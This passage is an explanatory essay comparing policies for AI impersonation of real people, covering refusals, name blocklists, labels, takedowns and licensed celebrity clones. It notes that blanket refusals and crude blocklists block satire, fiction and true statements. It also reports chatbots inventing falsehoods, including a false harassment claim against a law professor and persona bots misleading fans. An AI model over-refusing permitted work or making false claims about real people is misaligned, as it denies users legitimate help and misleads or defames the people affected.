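Refusing every request to write as a real person would make every version except E harder to produce, since E can be written without naming anyone. It would also block satire, historical fiction, school exercises and a celebrity's own assistant. A determined seller could still hire a copywriter or run a model on a private computer. Meta lets others download its Llama models but can't watch what happens on their machines, so its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations through web forms and by email.

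A narrower refusal would block fewer legitimate requests. A model could decline to write a first-person testimonial for a named product unless the user says the celebrity has approved it. The seller in version C could lie, but the lie would be good evidence of bad faith in court. A comic novelist who wanted a fake advertisement would occasionally have to explain that it was a joke.

Blocking a list of protected names is simple but very crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had earlier falsely accused of sexual harassment. Another was David Mayer, a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking Turley's name prevented new falsehoods about him, but also true statements about him and anyone who shared his name.

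Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars the names of real people from prompts and titles for generative AI content, with some exceptions. This is tolerable for stock pictures, since few customers need a picture of a particular person, but a writing tool with the same rule couldn't draft a film review. Lists of banned names also tend to favour famous people, so they would probably have left out the lesser-known academics in Grammarly's Expert Review.

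Labels restrict satire and fiction much less, though they spoil some deadpan jokes. They work for readers who see them, and the EU already requires some of them, but they are easily lost when someone copies the text. Labels also don't excuse every impersonation. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* states that disclosing the use of AI is "not a free pass to impersonate a person", and it requires fan channels to identify themselves in their name or handle. A similar rule for persona chatbots would put "fan-made" in the chatbot's name, where a screenshot is more likely to include it.

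When a platform removes material only on request, satire stays up until somebody complains, and a reviewer can then look at the context. YouTube considers whether the material is parody or satire and whether it shows a well-known person. But removal comes late. The Meta employee's chatbots had 10 million interactions before they were deleted, and deleting them did not correct what users had been told.

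Venning also has to find the text before she can complain. YouTube offers a tool that searches videos for a person's face. To use it, people must submit a government ID and a short video of themselves, according to Biometric Update. A chatbot site could use the same check to confirm that a complaint came from Venning. The check wouldn't find diaries that a model invents in her name, because the model can word each one differently and most fans read theirs in private. But a site could quickly find a public persona called "Clara Venning" by searching persona names.

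Licensed clones, such as Tony Robbins's, give fans a legitimate alternative but don't guarantee accuracy. When Meta launched AI characters based on Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and other stars who had agreed to take part, Fortune (2023) found that the characters often failed to acknowledge the celebrities' sponsors and sometimes insulted them. If sites allowed only licensed personas, a politician could block a satirical chatbot by refusing to license one.

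For persona chatbots, the rule that best balances benefit and restriction is probably that the chatbot may never claim to be the real person when a user sincerely asks. Anthropic already forbids using its models to convince people that they are talking to a human, and requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each session or in the interface. A rule against claiming to be the real person would have stopped the worst of what Reuters found without banning parody. Users would lose a little immersion, since a Venning chatbot would have to step out of character for one sentence. The diary would still be false, and a fan who knows that she is talking to software may still believe that the real Venning fasts until one.
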